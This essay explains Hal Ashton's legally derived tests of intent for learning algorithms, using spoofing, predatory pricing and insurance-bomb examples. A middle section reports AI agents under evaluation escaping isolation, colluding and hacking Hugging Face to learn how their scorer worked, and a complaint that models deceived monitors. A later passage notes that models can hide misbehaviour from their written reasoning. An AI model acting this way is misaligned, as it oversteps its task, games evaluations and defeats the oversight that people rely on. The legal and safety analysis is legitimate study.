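# Hal Ashton's legal definitions of intent for algorithms

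## Why Ashton wants a legal definition of intent for algorithms

Hal Ashton's definitions of intent are tests for whether an algorithm did something in order to bring about a particular result. They draw on the criminal law of England and Wales, with some American law, and apply to algorithms that learn their behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following steps a programmer wrote. Ashton is a computer scientist who worked at University College London and then at Cambridge. His research focuses on "algorithmic misconduct", according to the OECD's profile *Hal Ashton*. He came to research after a career in alternative assets (investments such as hedge funds) and has since moved into regulatory technology, software that helps firms follow rules.

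The main paper went through three versions. Ashton posted the first in October 2020, and EasyChair's author page *Hal Ashton* lists it as *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law*. A second version followed in June 2021. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published the final one online in July 2022 as *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. It appeared four months before ChatGPT was released, and its examples are trading programs, recommender systems and a surgical robot.

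### The mental part of a crime

Most crimes have two parts. The *actus reus* is what the accused did, and the *mens rea* is the accused's state of mind while doing it. Lawyers rank these states of mind by how much blame they carry.

The same fatal shot can be murder, manslaughter or no crime, depending on the shooter's state of mind. A gunman who fires in order to kill the victim has direct intent, and the crime is murder. The next level down is oblique intent, which covers side effects that the actor regards as almost certain, and it can also support a murder conviction. A gunman who fires over people's heads for fun, knowing that the bullet may hit someone, is reckless, and a resulting death is usually manslaughter. Negligence ranks below recklessness and means that the actor misses a risk a reasonable person would have noticed. Some crimes, such as driving offences, require only negligence,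 but most negligent harm is dealt with in the civil courts. If nobody could have foreseen the death, there may be no crime.

English law has no settled definition of intent, which is odd given how much depends on the word. In *R v Moloney* (1985) Lord Bridge advised trial judges not to paraphrase the term and to rely on the jury's "good sense". American law is more explicit. Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many states have adapted, a person acts purposely if the result is his "conscious object", and knowingly if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it.

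If leaving questions of intent to jurors works, it is because jurors are people judging people. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, point out that trust in juries assumes a common understanding of the world, and that this assumption fails when the actor is an algorithm. Jurors would probably still be willing to judge an algorithm's intent. Markus Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), as Ashton and Franklin summarise it, found lay people comfortable with calling an algorithm's behaviour deceptive, although the everyday notion of deception includes an intent that someone should believe a falsehood. Ashton and Franklin also mention their own forthcoming experiments, for which they give no figures. These found only small differences in how people ascribe intent to algorithms, presumably as compared with humans. But jurors who are willing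 to see intent in an algorithm may not be good at identifying it, and may see it where there is none.

### A crime that nobody committed

Ashton calls an autonomous algorithm that has learned its own behaviour an *A-bot*. He treats its maker, owner and user as one party, the *principal*, which he admits is a simplification.

If a principal uses a program to steal, the law treats the program as a tool, like a crowbar, and the principal as the thief. But suppose a company tells an A-bot to make money, and the A-bot learns by trial and reward to do something that would be a crime if a human did it with intent. The A-bot has committed no crime, because it is not a legal person. The company did not intend the conduct either, and may not know about it. Prosecutors often use secondary liability to charge people who help or encourage an offender, but this requires somebody to have committed the original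 crime, and here nobody has. If recklessness or negligence is enough for the offence, prosecutors can still charge the principal if the outcome was foreseeable. If the offence requires intent, they may have no one to charge. Ashton worries that companies would then have a reason to give legally risky work to an A-bot, or to pretend that they had.

*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes a similar case. A company hands all its communications with investors to an AI system. The system learns that investors sign more often when it makes false statements about the company's products, so it starts making them. No employee reads the messages. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter certain agreements. The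 company knew that the system was making statements, but not that it was making any particular one. It was reckless only if it was aware that the system might make false statements and unreasonably took that risk, which is hard to show if it had tested the system and the behaviour surprised everyone. If the company acted neither knowingly nor recklessly, there is no criminal liability, even though false statements led the investors to sign.

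The Commission does not conclude that the law is inadequate. Often nobody is liable for a harm, and the Commission asks whether any such gap in liability would be acceptable. It also cites a scholar who thinks that criminal law can already cope, at least in the medium term. The Commission proposes no reforms, and none of the paper's 109 endnotes cites Ashton.

A definition of intent would help less here than one might hope. Even if a test showed that the A-bot was trying to mislead investors, it would not show that the company's directors had the same intent, and the Commission is explicit that the question is what the relevant person knew. Ashton concedes this. He argues only that if an accepted test existed, a company that chose not to run it would find it harder to plead ignorance, because English and American courts sometimes treat wilful blindness, a deliberate failure to look, as equivalent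 to knowledge. He leaves it to the courts to decide whether that would be enough for a conviction.

### Offences defined by their purpose

The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on who ends up paying. Some conduct is lawful unless the actor has a certain purpose. Ashton, building on the legal theorist Andrew Simester, calls offences of this kind *why-crimes*. Fraud by false representation in England requires, among other things, an intent to make a gain or cause a loss. Australian competition law forbids pricing with the purpose of eliminating or substantially damaging a competitor. Spoofing, which is placing orders on a market with the intent to cancel them, is also a why-crime. So are attempts, where no harm has happened yet and only the intent makes the preparations criminal.

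When a shop cuts its prices below a rival's and the rival goes under, the shop's intent determines whether this was ordinary competition or predatory pricing, since the prices are the same in both cases. If an A-bot sets the prices, we need a definition of what it means for the A-bot to aim at the rival's ruin before we can say whether predatory pricing took place, let alone who is responsible. Without that definition, the company cannot check the A-bot before release, the regulator cannot show afterwards that anything went wrong, and the programmer cannot build the prohibition into the training.

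An engineer might reply that an algorithm's intentions do not matter if it is unable to do harm. That is true, but making an algorithm unable to commit a why-crime would mean blocking all price cuts or all cancelled orders, which are what the algorithm is for.

Ashton takes the definition from law partly for democratic reasons, although psychology and philosophy also have accounts of intent. Courts and legislatures have worked on the legal concept in public over a long time. A definition that a programmer made up would lack that standing, and people could fairly suspect that the programmer chose it because it was easy to code.

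Ashton sets aside whether algorithms should be legal persons and whether anyone could sensibly blame or punish them. He needs the reader to accept only that intent can exist outside a human mind. As examples, he mentions companies, which courts can convict of crimes, and New Caledonian crows, which bend wire into hooks to get at food. The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks because a company consists of people who have intentions, an objection Ashton raises himself. The crows seem to me the better example for a general reader, but neither shows that any particular algorithm has intentions.

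### The case for ignoring the machine's intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), two law professors at Yale, share Ashton's worry that a law requiring intent will let users of AI escape liability, but they think it is a mistake to look for intent in the machine. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose in a human, they would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. In general, they think nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Their approach would close the loophole that worries Ashton without anyone having to look inside an algorithm.

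Ayres and Balkin's main example is a chatbot that invents crimes when a user asks for a list of the ones someone has committed. Under American law, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to apply this test to a language model. They would treat the model like a product with a defective design and ask whether its makers tested it, filtered its output and warned its users. They also cite a Senate bill of December 2023 that would similarly have imposed liability for securities violations without proof of a guilty mind, unless the person responsible took reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

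Two years earlier, Ashton had answered that legislators put intent into these offences to keep ordinary conduct out of them. Without that requirement, any untrue statement or competitive price could bring a criminal charge. Ayres and Balkin's reply to this kind of worry draws on *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man who sent online threats understood their threatening nature, because speakers who fear a mistaken prosecution will censor themselves. They argue that a program has no such fear and no liberty to protect, so this reason for asking about its state of mind does not apply.

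This is right about the program, but the penalty would fall on the retailer using it. A retailer that faced prosecution whenever its pricing algorithm undercut a weak rival would set the algorithm to undercut less, and shoppers would pay more. The presumption of intent makes this problem worse, because almost any price cut will foreseeably cause a rival losses. The reasonable-care standard works better, but someone still has to specify what the retailer should take care to prevent, and under the Australian rule that is pricing with a certain purpose. Ayres and Balkin apply their thesis to defamation and copyright, where the harm can be identified without knowing the purpose. A false accusation, for example, hurts its victim whatever produced it. For such harms their approach is simpler than Ashton's and probably better, but for why-crimes it seems to need something like his definitions, unless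 the offences are rewritten.

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay argue that a program's lack of a mind does not prevent the law from treating its conduct as intentional. On their account, legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of anyone's mental state, and courts infer it, impute it and sometimes invent it. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had suggested that he was serious. Gervais and Nay therefore ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the particular legal rule. Under this approach, responsibility goes to the humans behind the system, and the system does not need legal personality.

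They also ran an experiment in which they told an AI agent to build a working web server with a login system, then sabotaged it with missing files, blocked permissions and corrupted settings. In fifty trials the agent often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never swapped the goal for an easier one. Courts treat that kind of persistence in a human as a sign of purpose. The result supports Ashton's assumption that talk of an algorithm's aims can have some content. It does not address his problem, however, because the experimenters supplied the goal. An A-bot that a company has told to make money will no doubt persist in making money, but a competition regulator needs to know whether it intended to ruin its rival as a means of doing so.

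### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence of why they did it is unusually good, because the evaluation organisation METR examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, though it had to leave much of the reading to other, often unreliable, AI agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway.

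California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the state's attorney general filed on 16 November, does not appear to need a legal definition of intent for algorithms. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance provisions, alleging that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. The state wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the allegation that the company "knowingly" developed models without the necessary safeguards, so the state of mind in question is the company's. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI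 over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

This is much closer to Ayres and Balkin's approach than to Ashton's, because it concerns a company's responsibility for foreseeable risk and inadequate precautions. The case also suits their approach, since the claims are civil and an intrusion into someone else's servers is a visible harm whatever the intruder wanted.

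Accusing an algorithm of deception raises the question of intent again. The complaint, as Boone quotes it, accuses OpenAI's models of attempts to "deceive monitors about their misbehavior". But Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the METR inquiry, that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Both statements may be true, since a monitor can be a program and the complaint covers more than the July attack. Finding out whether they conflict would require a definition of what counts as an attempt to deceive when the actor is an algorithm. An agent that tampers with its own log may want a person to believe something false, or it may only want a scoring program to return a pass, and the altered log looks the same either way.

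## A trading algorithm that cancels its orders: direct intent

Spoofing is a why-crime, meaning that the trader's intent makes a series of otherwise lawful visible steps criminal. On a futures exchange, people buy and sell contracts for later delivery. They may place orders to buy, called bids, and orders to sell, called offers, and they may cancel them. An order executes, or fills, when another trader accepts it. Since 2010, US law has prohibited traders from placing a bid or an offer that they intend to cancel before it executes.

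The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, explained how it reads the rule in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). Recklessness is not enough to break the rule, and a trader who cancels an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade commits no offence. Even a single order can break the law if the trader placed it with the wrong intent. Industry groups feared that the rule would cover honest trading that looks the same from outside, so they asked the CFTC to require manipulative intent as well. The CFTC refused because the statute contains no such requirement. The case therefore depends on what the trader meant to do with the order when placing it.

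### How a jury found intent in Michael Coscia's program

Suppose corn futures trade at $3.05 a bushel and a trader wants to buy at $3.00. The trader places a small order to buy at $3.00, then large orders to sell at $3.04, $3.03 and so on. Other traders see what looks like a glut and lower their prices. When the small order fills, the trader cancels the large ones, and can then run the scheme in reverse to sell at a higher price. This example comes from *United States v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), in which a US appeals court upheld a commodities trader's conviction for spoofing and fraud.

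Coscia did this by computer for about ten weeks in 2011. One round of buying and selling copper futures took roughly two-thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times, made $1.4 million and received a three-year prison sentence.

The prosecution inferred Coscia's intent from the program he had commissioned and its trading record. Jeremiah Park, who designed the program, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a set time (usually milliseconds), when one of them began to fill, or once the small orders had filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders filled, against 0.08% of his large ones. On a second exchange, the figures were about 52% and 0.5%. That exchange's compliance director found this difference very odd, because most traders place orders of roughly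 one size and so have only one cancellation rate. Other high-frequency traders left 65% of their large orders open for more than a second, while Coscia left 0.57%.

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible set him apart from them. Ripple accepted that no single piece of evidence necessarily established spoofing but held that the evidence taken together was enough. He also distinguished Coscia's large orders from lawful ones such as stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale when the price reaches a certain level. Traders design those to execute if a particular event happens, whereas Coscia designed his large orders to avoid execution. Both kinds of order depended on conditions, but Coscia's program cancelled in response to nearly everything that could happen to a large order, including the start of a fill.

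### The same behaviour without a designer's instructions

In Ashton's example, a company uses a trading algorithm, the *trade-bot*, to trade S&P futures (contracts on an index of large American companies) and tells it to make profits within certain risk limits. The trade-bot learns by trial and reward while it trades. It soon starts cancelling almost all of its orders, and there is no witness like Jeremiah Park to testify.

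An algorithm might learn to spoof this way. It happens to place a large sell order while its small buy order is waiting. The price dips, the small order fills cheaply, and the algorithm cancels the large one before anyone accepts it. The profit makes the algorithm slightly more likely to repeat the sequence, and after enough repetitions it has a strategy that nobody at the company described or asked for.

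Ashton says the cancellation rate cannot show whether a trade-bot has spoofed. A bot that cancels often may place every order intending it to be filled, and cancel when prices move. A bot that cancels no more than its competitors may still be spoofing, if it plans to cancel certain orders under certain conditions and trades honestly the rest of the time. He is right about a single overall rate. The Coscia figures were persuasive because they compared two groups of orders from the same trader, and an investigator could make the same comparison for a trade-bot. But this would work only for a bot that spoofs often and in a regular pattern, and the law also covers a single spoof order.

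Before defining intent, Ashton lists seven things that any definition must respect if it is to fit the criminal law:

1. An agent can intend only results that it foresees.
2. A directly intended result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from a great distance and happens to hit still intended to kill.
3. The agent's own beliefs about causes and chances are the ones that count, even if they are wrong.
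4. Intent does not depend on success.
5. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps it must bring about to get there.
6. An agent can intend a side effect, in the oblique sense, without wanting it.
7. An agent can intend a future result of a future action only if it has a commitment to act.

Ashton's definition of direct intent has four conditions, and the trade-bot easily meets two of them. *Free agency* requires that the agent could have acted differently, and the trade-bot could have placed a smaller order or none. *Knowledge* requires that the agent can observe or infer the result, which the trade-bot can do because it sends the cancellation itself and receives the exchange's confirmation.

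*Foreseeable causality* means that the action can cause the result, by the agent's own current estimate. Ashton treats the cancellation as a result of placing the order, even though the bot must take a further step to cancel it. A trade-bot that forecasts what will happen to its orders meets this condition even if it assigns cancellation a low probability. It is harder to say whether a trade-bot that makes no forecasts meets it.

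The last condition, *aim*, requires the agent to aim at the result or desire it. Almost every trader who places an order meets the other conditions, so this one must distinguish the spoofer from everyone else. Ashton admits that definitions of intent tend to shift the difficulty onto another word, and his own shifts it onto "aim".

### Three tests of aim

The broadest test, *implicit aim*, appears only in the preprint of *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021). Under this test, an agent aims at a foreseeable result if it had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause that result. Ashton defended this as describing what courts already do, since they cannot observe the accused's thoughts and must judge by the choice made. For example, someone of sound mind who picks up a gun he knows to be loaded, points it at another person's head and fires can hardly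 deny aiming to do harm.

The shooting example is persuasive because the shooter obviously fires to cause harm, but implicit aim also applies where nobody wants harm. A driver knows that any journey might end in a collision and could have stayed at home, so under this test the driver aims at the collision. The test is broader than recklessness, which requires the risk to be unreasonable. Ashton noticed part of the problem and remarked that a very safe autonomous vehicle built on this principle might never leave the garage. In the futures market, a trader can avoid cancelling an order by never placing one, so every order with a foreseeable chance of cancellation would count as spoofing. The published definition omits implicit aim.

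Ashton instead offers the *failure test*, which he takes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A result is an aim if the actor would consider the action a failure without it. Ashton describes this failure as disappointment, so the trade-bot intended to cancel its order if it is disappointed when another trader accepts the order first. For an algorithm that assigns a number to each state of the world, disappointment can simply mean a lower number.

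Some algorithms assign no such numbers, and for these Ashton proposes a test called *counterfactual aim*. An agent aims at a result if it would have chosen a different action had the original one been unable to produce that result. An investigator can apply this test by studying only the agent's choices, which makes it attractive for an algorithm whose workings are obscure.

But people often do something only because they can back out. A shopper may buy a coat only because the shop accepts returns, and still intend to keep it. Honest traders, too, may place orders only because they can cancel them. A market maker earns a living by offering both to buy and to sell, and cancels orders when the price moves because they would then fill on bad terms. The following invented example, which is not Ashton's, applies the tests to such a trader.

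| | Spoofer | Honest market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Order cancelled (90% of cases) | gains 5 | gains 0 |
| Order fills (10% of cases) | loses 20 | gains 2 |
| Average result | +2.5 | +0.2 |
| Average result if cancelling were impossible | −20 | −0.7 |

Without the option to cancel, the spoofer's order would stay in the market until it filled, at a loss of 20. The market maker would still gain 2 in a tenth of cases but would lose 1 in the other nine-tenths, when the order filled late. Both traders would do better by placing no order. Under counterfactual aim, both therefore count as aiming to cancel, so the honest market maker counts as a spoofer.

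The failure test gives a better answer. The spoofer's scheme has failed if the order fills, whereas a market maker's order that fills has served its purpose. This holds as long as "not cancelled" means an ordinary fill. If the exchange instead loses the cancellation message after the price has moved, the market maker loses 1 and is disappointed too, and the failure test gives the same wrong answer as counterfactual aim. So an investigator has to consider the fills the trader expected when placing the order and ignore any later mishaps.

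Counterfactual aim also works better if we apply it to the fill as well as to the cancellation. Suppose the order could never fill. The market maker would gain nothing from placing it, so even a tiny fee would deter it, but the spoofer would still place it every time and collect 5. The market maker therefore counts as aiming at a fill and the spoofer does not, which fits Ripple's description of spoof orders as ones that the trader never intends to fill. This check goes beyond the statute, which mentions only the intent to cancel.

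Even if one of these tests showed that the trade-bot was spoofing, that would not settle whether the company is liable. Ashton thinks the company's position is closer to recklessly letting an agent spoof than to doing the spoofing itself.

### Algorithms that do not predict

Before we can speak of an A-bot's intent, Ashton requires that it have a causal model of the world, so that it can predict what its actions will bring about, and preferences over states of the world, so that it has aims. The 2021 preprint listed ten requirements, including a second causal model, accurate by some accepted benchmark, against which a court could compare the algorithm's own.

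*What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques* (Ashton, 2021) explains that a program meant to make an algorithm obey a law against spoofing needs a memory of what the algorithm has done and a forecast of what it will do next. (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward.) The program has to deal with a sequence of actions and the purpose behind them, whereas it could enforce a speed limit by checking the current speed. Ashton concluded that a model for planning seems unavoidable.

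Many successful algorithms have no model for predicting the consequences of their actions. In model-free reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns only which action to take in each situation. A trade-bot of this kind places a large sell order because the current state of the market matches states in which large sell orders have been profitable. It has no estimate of what the order will cause, so on a plain reading it fails the foreseeable causality condition and intends nothing. This would be awkward because a company could avoid the definition by choosing a simpler design.

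Ashton and Franklin try to close this gap by comparing model-free algorithms to people acting from habit. Philosophers generally accept that habitual actions can be intentional. Ashton's example in the 2022 paper is a commuter who travels home without thinking about the route but still intends to get home. Ashton and Franklin posted their preprint in January 2025, but it has a 2022 copyright line, so the argument is probably about as old as the published definitions.

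Many of these algorithms learn a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from each state. Ashton and Franklin suggest using it in practice to test for disappointment. Because the algorithm has no model of what its actions cause, they would take one from its training environment, meaning the data or the simulator. They conclude that we may be able to call a model-free algorithm intentional only when we consider it together with that environment.

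The value function and the reward at each step together distinguish the two traders in the invented example. The spoofer's order has a value of 2.5 when it is placed, which is the average result. A cancellation then brings 5, which is 2.5 better than expected, and a fill brings a loss of 20, which is 22.5 worse. The market maker's order starts with a value of 0.2, so a fill is 1.8 better than expected and a cancellation is 0.2 worse. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compute this difference between actual and expected results during training and learn from it.

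Real cases would be harder because a value function shows which results are welcome, and a welcome result need not be an aim. Someone who cycles to work to save money may be glad of the exercise, and a little disappointed without it, but would not call the journey a failure. The function's estimates are also least reliable for rare events, and a successful spoofer's large orders are very rarely filled. If a trade-bot's large orders filled as seldom as Coscia's did in Chicago, it would have learned what a fill costs from fewer than one in a thousand of them.

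The training environment can supply some of the missing evidence. If the trade-bot learned in a simulator, investigators could change the simulated traders so that they no longer react to large orders, and train a new copy. If the new copy stops placing large orders and then cancelling them, that would be good evidence that the original learned this behaviour because of its effect on other traders.

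But it is evidence about why training produced the behaviour, and Ashton's third requirement is that the agent's own beliefs decide the matter. Humans evolved a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors store energy, but people don't eat biscuits with the intention of storing energy. The comparison with the commuter doesn't solve this problem, because a commuter who stops to think can say where the road leads, and a model-free algorithm has nothing comparable to consult. Ashton and Franklin partly concede this when they say that talk of the algorithm's "belief" may stretch the word too far. Their proposal works better as a rule for attributing intent to the algorithm and its training taken together. The law could adopt such a rule, but it would not follow from the existing one.

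Ashton's example also poses a practical obstacle. The trade-bot learns while it trades, so its training environment is the live market, and nobody can rerun last month's market with different traders.

### Looking inside an A-bot

At the original trial in *R v Moloney*, the judge told the jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. Ashton thinks we can sometimes look inside an A-bot to find its intent. The 2021 preprint described an algorithm's judgements of what is foreseeable as presumably "perfectly observable", given some access. The published version claims this only for some designs and only to some degree. It adds that when investigators can't read an A-bot's internals, they can put it back into the situation in a simulator, much as air accident investigators recreate a crash.

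The more modest claim is stronger because an experiment can reveal an aim without anyone interpreting the algorithm's inner workings. In the invented example, the spoofer's average result is 5 minus 25 times the chance of a fill, so the order is not worth placing when that chance is above 20%. The market maker's average result is 2 times the chance of a fill, so a higher chance makes the order more attractive. Investigators could show the trade-bot recorded market conditions, make a fill more likely, and see whether it withdraws. They could not set the chance directly, so they would have to alter whatever the bot has learned to associate with fills, such as the number of buyers waiting, and this may change its behaviour for other reasons too.

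For all of this, the company would have to keep a copy of the trade-bot from the time of each suspicious order, because a bot that keeps learning is a slightly different algorithm each day. Coscia's prosecutors could call his programmer to testify years after the trades, but nobody can examine a version of a bot that the company has overwritten.

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, which could make a trade-bot built on one easier to examine. But if developers penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, it can learn to stop mentioning misbehaviour while continuing to misbehave. A trade-bot trained not to write about decoy orders might still place them, with less evidence of this in its records.

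## A bomb on an insured plane: side effects that count as intended

The owner of a plane hides a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The owner has nothing against the passengers, but knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. The Law Commission used this case in a 2015 report on violent offences, and Ashton borrowed it. Under the failure test, the owner does not aim at the deaths, because a payout without deaths would suit the owner at least as well. A jury in England can still convict the owner of murder based on oblique intent, since the deaths are an almost certain side effect.

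Ashton argued in the 2021 preprint that algorithms are more likely to commit offences through side effects than by aiming to commit them. An A-bot that pursues a single result and lacks common sense may adopt a plan so careless that any human would reject it.

### From Bentham's hunter to the Law Commission

Jeremy Bentham, who coined the term, imagined a hunter who shoots at a stag knowing that the arrow is just as likely to hit King William II. Bentham concluded that the hunter killed the king intentionally, "but obliquely so". A modern court would probably call the hunter reckless, because even odds are far from certainty.

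The current direction to juries in England and Wales comes from *R v Woollin* (1999). Jurors may find intent only if they are sure that death or serious injury was a "virtual certainty" as a result of the accused's actions, and that the accused realised this. This is a problem if the bomb is unreliable, because planting it does not then make the deaths virtually certain. The Law Commission had avoided this problem in wording it proposed in 1993, under which a person intends a side effect if he knows that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events" if he succeeded in his purpose.

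Ashton presents the 1993 wording as a later improvement on *Woollin*, but it predates that case and was only a proposal. Public standing is one reason he takes his definitions from law, and the part based on this wording has less of it.

His published definition of oblique intent has three conditions:

1. The agent intends some other result through the same action.
2. That other result is not the opposite of the side effect, or of anything the side effect needs in order to happen. Ashton calls this condition "no intention to avoid".
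3. By the agent's own estimate, the side effect is almost certain, either because the action causes it or because the action and the intended result together cause it.

### Why counterfactual tests miss the deaths

Computer scientists and psychologists had written formal definitions of intent, and Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies two of them to the plane example. He first builds a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations for working out what would change if someone set one variable by hand. The owner either plants the bomb or goes shopping. If he plants it, it explodes, and the explosion kills everyone on board and, separately, makes the insurer pay. The payout is worth 100 to the owner, shopping is worth 1, and the deaths are worth a negative number, *k*. Ashton leaves *k* open, but it has to be above −99 or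 the owner would go shopping. If *k* were −10, for example, bombing would be worth 90.

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) gives the older definition, which was developed to explain how people judge trolley problems, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. The method takes the best outcome that the agent can foresee from its plan and removes parts of it. If the agent would then choose a different plan, it intended those parts. Without the payout, bombing is worth −10 and the owner goes shopping, so the owner intends the payout. The owner also intends the explosion, because without it there is no payout. The owner does not intend the deaths, because bombing without them is worth 100 and the owner still plants the bomb.

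*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) tests for intent by imagining that a result is guaranteed, instead of imagining it removed as the earlier method does. In this case, the test is whether the owner would still have a reason to plant the bomb if the payout were coming anyway.

| Guaranteed even if the owner goes shopping | Value of shopping | Value of bombing |
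|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 90 |
| Deaths | −9 | 90 |
| Payout | 101 | 90 |
| Payout and deaths | 91 | 90 |

An agent intends to affect a variable if it belongs to a set of variables that, if guaranteed, would make some alternative at least as good as the action, and if guaranteeing only part of that set would not be enough. Guaranteeing the payout would be enough by itself, but guaranteeing only the deaths would not. Guaranteeing both would also be enough, but that set doesn't qualify because the payout alone is sufficient. The owner therefore intends the payout and not the deaths.

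Ashton's restatement of the second check contains a mistake. He compares the set only with smaller sets that still include the variable under test, so to test the deaths, one would compare "payout and deaths" with "deaths" but never with "payout". The pair would pass both checks, and the owner would directly intend the deaths. Ashton concludes the opposite, which is the result the original wording gives. His worked example also treats a set of four variables as minimal when the payout alone is enough, and it mistakenly lists the passengers' survival instead of their deaths among the results the owner obliquely intends. These mistakes don't weaken his argument that both definitions miss the deaths.

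The answer also depends on how the modeller chooses the variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley problem in which the body of the one person stops the trolley before it reaches the five. The agent intends only the hit if the model has separate variables for hitting the person and for the person's death, but intends the death if one variable covers both. Similarly, a model with a single variable for "the plane explodes and everyone dies" would make the deaths part of the owner's plan, so a defence lawyer would prefer a model that separates the explosion from the deaths. Oblique intent makes this choice less important, because the deaths count as intended in either model.

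A second insurance policy causes a different problem. Suppose two insurers would each pay 100. If either payout became impossible, the owner would still plant the bomb for the other, so under a test that removes one result at a time, the owner intends neither. Ashton notices this problem in his version of the 2015 definition, and the counterfactual aim test in his main paper has it too. The original definitions seem to avoid it because they work with sets. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis bombs a lunch table because he wants both of the people sitting there dead. He would have done it for either victim, so under a one-at-a-time test he didn't intend to kill anyone. If both reasons are removed together, the test correctly counts both deaths as intended.

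### A threshold for side effects

Ashton keeps the two definitions for direct intent and adds a rule for side effects. The owner obliquely intends the deaths if either of these is true:

- P(deaths, given that the owner plants the bomb) > C
- P(deaths, given that the owner plants the bomb and the insurer pays) > C

C is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for "almost certain". Ashton does not specify its value, but a court would presumably want it close to 1.

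His example is a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding. With *k* at −10, planting it is worth 1.35 on average, which is still slightly better than shopping. By the first route, the probability of deaths is 0.015, far below any sensible threshold. By the second route, it is 1, because the insurer pays only if the plane explodes, and an explosion kills everyone. The Model Penal Code's category of "knowledge" would not cover this case, and neither would the *Woollin* direction, read literally, because both depend only on how likely the conduct is to cause the deaths.

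The second route seems right here. Long odds do not excuse the distant assassin, and a bomber should not be in a better legal position because the bomb is less likely to work. But the same reasoning can go too far with why-crimes. Suppose a shop cuts its prices to try to win every customer in town. It will probably fail, but if it succeeded, its only rival would certainly close. By the second route, the shop obliquely intends the rival's ruin, although it is only competing hard. The Australian rule on predatory pricing refers to purpose, so oblique intent should not be enough to break it. A programmer who built all of Ashton's definitions into a pricing algorithm as one general prohibition would lose the distinction between purpose and oblique intent.

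The honest market maker from the spoofing case does not count as intending to cancel its orders. Almost all of them end in cancellation, so the first route applies. But it places them to have them filled, which is the opposite of cancelling them, so the "no intention to avoid" condition is not met.

AI safety researchers often use "side effect" in a different sense. *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs* (Ashton, 2022) attributes to Amodei and colleagues (2016) the view that a side effect is any negative effect that the agent's reward function does not explicitly represent. In the plane model, this definition gets the classification backwards. The deaths would not be a side effect, because the owner's preferences give them a value, while the explosion would be one, because it has no value of its own. Ashton instead lists what the agent intends,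 adds the steps needed to achieve it, and calls everything else the action causes a side effect. He worries that calling a harm a side effect already lowers someone's responsibility for it, often before anyone has asked what the algorithm was trying to do.

### The surgeon whose patient will probably die

Ashton's next example is a robot that removes brain tumours more skilfully than any human surgeon. One patient is certain to die without an operation and almost certain to die with one. The robot operates and the patient dies. The death does not count as intended, because the robot was trying to save the patient and so did not meet the "no intention to avoid" condition.

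Suppose instead that the robot's training rewarded it for removing tumours and ignored whether patients lived. Removing a tumour is not the opposite of death, so the same operation on the same patient would count as an obliquely intended killing. Ashton says oblique intent may be easier to prove than direct intent because a court needs to know only that the agent intended something. This is true of a reliable bomb, but in the surgeon's case the court has to know what the robot was aiming at. The second route always requires this, because it depends on what would happen if the aim succeeded.

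Even a successful operation injures the patient, and the condition does not cover that injury because a wound is not the opposite of survival. The legal scholar J. C. Smith, whose work suggested the condition, described a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury. Under Ashton's wording, the father intends the injury but not the child's death. Someone who diverts a trolley towards one person to save five would likewise obliquely intend that person's death.

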